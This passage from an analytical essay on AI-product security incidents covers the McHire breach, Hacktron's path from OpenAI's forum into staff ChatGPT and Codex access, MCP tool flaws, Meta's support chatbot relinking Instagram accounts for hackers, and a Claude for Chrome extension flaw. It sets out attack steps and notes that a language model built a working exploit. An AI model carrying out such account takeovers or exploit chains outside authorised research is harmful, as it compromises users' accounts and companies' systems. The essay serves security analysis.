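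The separate AI Incident Database also lists the case, as *Incident 1179*. The entry includes Olivia among the AI systems involved, but its automated classification gives the main cause as "Human". That doesn't really conflict with the OECD's label, since a case can involve AI and still be people's fault. The choice of label matters when somebody counts entries, because McHire belongs in a count of what goes wrong when companies adopt AI products but not in a count of AI systems that malfunction.

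### The argument about haste

Several commentators blamed a rush to adopt AI. William Leichter of PointGuard AI told TechSpective that companies hurry to use each new technology while experienced security staff get sidelined. He said this had happened with cloud computing and now "it's AI's turn". PointGuard AI sells AI security, and its *McDonald's AI Security Breach* promotes its product alongside its account of the case. Gupta warned against a "rush to deploy new technology" in a CSO Online article, which the AI Incident Database lists as *McDonald's AI hiring tool's password '123456' exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025).

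The dates don't fit this argument well. Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and the boom in generative AI began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Paradox.ai had about six years to find the forgotten account, which suggests neglect rather than hurry.

A weaker version of the argument is still possible. Paradox.ai may have hurried in 2019, when chatbots for hiring were already a selling point, or McDonald's may have hurried when it bought the product. The missing check may also date from after the account was created. Showing any of this would require evidence, such as a launch date that cut a security review short, and the published remarks of Leichter and Gupta include none.

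Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence Security, made a criticism that fits the dates better. He told TechSpective that a password like 123456 on a live system is a sign of deeper problems with a company's security culture and governance. His firm sells API protection, so he too has a commercial interest, but the reused passwords that Krebs on Security found on a Paradox.ai developer's device give his criticism some support.

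The better case against automated hiring is that it collects so much data in one place. If every restaurant kept its applications in a filing cabinet, a thief who broke into one restaurant would get only that restaurant's applications. McHire kept applications from about 90% of McDonald's franchisees in one supplier's system, and a single missing check exposed them all. The chat format probably increased the amount of data stored, because the system kept abandoned conversations along with completed applications.

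But a company can build a data store like that without a chatbot. The CSO Online article mentions that TalentHook, an online system for tracking job applicants, had leaked almost 26 million files that same week through a badly configured storage container. The article doesn't connect that leak with AI. In both cases, recruiting software kept many employers' applicant data in one place. A cheap chatbot that is available at all hours gives employers one more reason to buy such software, and in that limited sense automation made the McHire case worse.

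In the same article, Kobi Nissan of MineOS, which sells privacy software, sensibly advised that an AI system that handles personal data should have the same access controls and audits as a company's core business systems. If McDonald's had followed that advice, it would have examined McHire's staff login and database as closely as its payroll system.

### Ordinary flaws at AI companies in 2026

AI companies' own systems also have ordinary flaws. On July 25, 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used OpenAI's public help forum to get into the company's private source code. In *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they describe a chain of two flaws. The first, in a software library that decodes images, let them take control of the forum by uploading a picture. People can log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. The second flaw, a mistake in OpenAI's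 single sign-on, let the researchers move from the forum into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees.

Those accounts also gave the researchers access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which at least one employee had connected to the company's code on GitHub. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code to prove they had access, then stopped. The whole effort took less than 72 hours. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026), from the news site The Hacker News, notes that this was security research, not a real attack.

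The image flaw was already public. In *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, Cornelißen (2026) compared Hacktron's account with the official security notices and found that the library's developers had fixed the flaw in a newer version. The forum software relied on Debian, a widely used version of Linux, which was still distributing the library without the fix. OpenAI's forum, like McHire, was therefore open to attack for an ordinary reason, but OpenAI depended on other people's updates, while Paradox.ai only had to close its own account.

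OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid the researchers $6,500. It said that its bug bounty program excludes the forum, which another company hosts, and that the payment was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. Such exclusions are common, but a malicious attacker would have ignored this one. At both McHire and OpenAI, the entry point was a login or site that the better-known company didn't run.

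The researchers in the OpenAI case did use language models. An older version of Anthropic's Claude found that the forum's copy of the library lacked security fixes. A newer one, Claude Opus 5, then built the working attack in hours instead of days, according to Cornelißen. If models make old flaws this much easier to find and exploit, a company can't count on a forgotten flaw going unnoticed for six years, as the one at McHire apparently did.

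A second case concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It gives AI assistants a common way to connect to other software, for example to read files or manage a cloud account. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), published by Newsweek in November 2026, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on the standard. In a controlled test, its researchers got past some authentication checks in a tool from Amazon Web Services and carried out unauthorized operations in a test cloud account. Amazon confirmed the flaw in October and told users to upgrade.

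Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, said the flaws came mainly from how developers had used the standard, not from the standard itself. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. All five flaws that Alt Security had made public had fixes by then, but many of those it had reported privately did not.

Hen blamed haste, saying "It's hard to get it right when you move so fast." She has a business interest in this explanation, but the dates support it. The standard was only two years old, and she said that almost every company now ran software built on it. But nobody has compared these tools with other software of the same age, which might have just as many flaws.

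### Attacks through the assistant

In other cases, the attackers went through the AI product itself. The largest was the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot, which 404 Media had reported. Meta later stated in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach affected 20,225 people, and that it began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31. Unlike in the McHire case, hackers abused the access they gained. According to Krebs on Security (2026), they briefly defaced the Instagram account of the Obama White House and took over short account names that can sell for large sums.

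A hacker started an ordinary password reset, opened the support chat and asked the bot to link the account to a new email address. The bot sent a code to that address, and the hacker could then set a new password. The hackers said this failed on accounts with a second login step.

People disagree about what went wrong, much as they did over McHire. Ian Goldin, a researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug kept a separate piece of code from checking that the new email address belonged to the account.

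The technical part of Meta's explanation is plausible, although the company has an interest in defending its chatbot. The hackers didn't need to argue with the bot or disguise their instructions. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case barely qualified as that kind of attack. Willison (2026) advised companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* describes the bot as a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who has none.

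So the missing check was outside the model, as it was at McHire. But Meta had also let a chatbot change who controlled an account, and Meta can't really separate that tool from the check it relied on. The company seems to have accepted this in practice, since it disabled the chatbot, removed the code that let it reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots.

This case gives the argument about haste more support than McHire does. According to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), Meta announced the support assistant in March 2026, so the breach began within weeks of the announcement. The launch date isn't certain, though, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* quotes a post about the tool that Meta published in December. A short gap between launch and abuse also doesn't prove that Meta skipped tests.

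A July 2026 case involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click came from a person. An attacker would first have had to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer. Manifold Security rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking first.

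Here too, the fix is an ordinary check on where a command comes from. The Instagram and Chrome cases show that attackers can get in through an assistant, but neither is a good example of prompt injection, a harder problem that checking email addresses or clicks would do nothing to prevent.

### How far one flaw reaches

The attacks at OpenAI and on Claude for Chrome did more damage, or could have, because of what people had connected to their assistants. An OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, which would once have held mainly conversations, gave access to the company's source code because a coding agent was connected to it, as eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI's Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) also stresses. rootxharsh and colleagues note that users can also connect Slack and email, which the researchers didn't try to reach.

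Single sign-on has the same weakness, as Curry and his friends showed at BMW. But a company's own administrators usually decide which applications a central login opens, while users can often connect services to an assistant themselves, so the company may not know how much a thief could reach with one employee's account. An assistant can also act on what it reaches, so a thief may be able to change things as well as read them.

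Olivia had no such connections, as far as anyone has reported. The McHire flaw was harmful because a single check protected so many applicants' data, whereas the harm at OpenAI came from how many systems one account could reach. A buyer would have missed both problems by testing only how a chatbot responds to hostile prompts.

Like the break-ins at McHire and Chattr, these cases don't show how often either kind of attack happens, and neither do the incident databases. The OECD's monitor relies on news reports and, according to its methodology, probably covers only some of the cases. Both databases label the kind of harm in their McHire entries, but not whether the attacker got in through the model or bypassed it.
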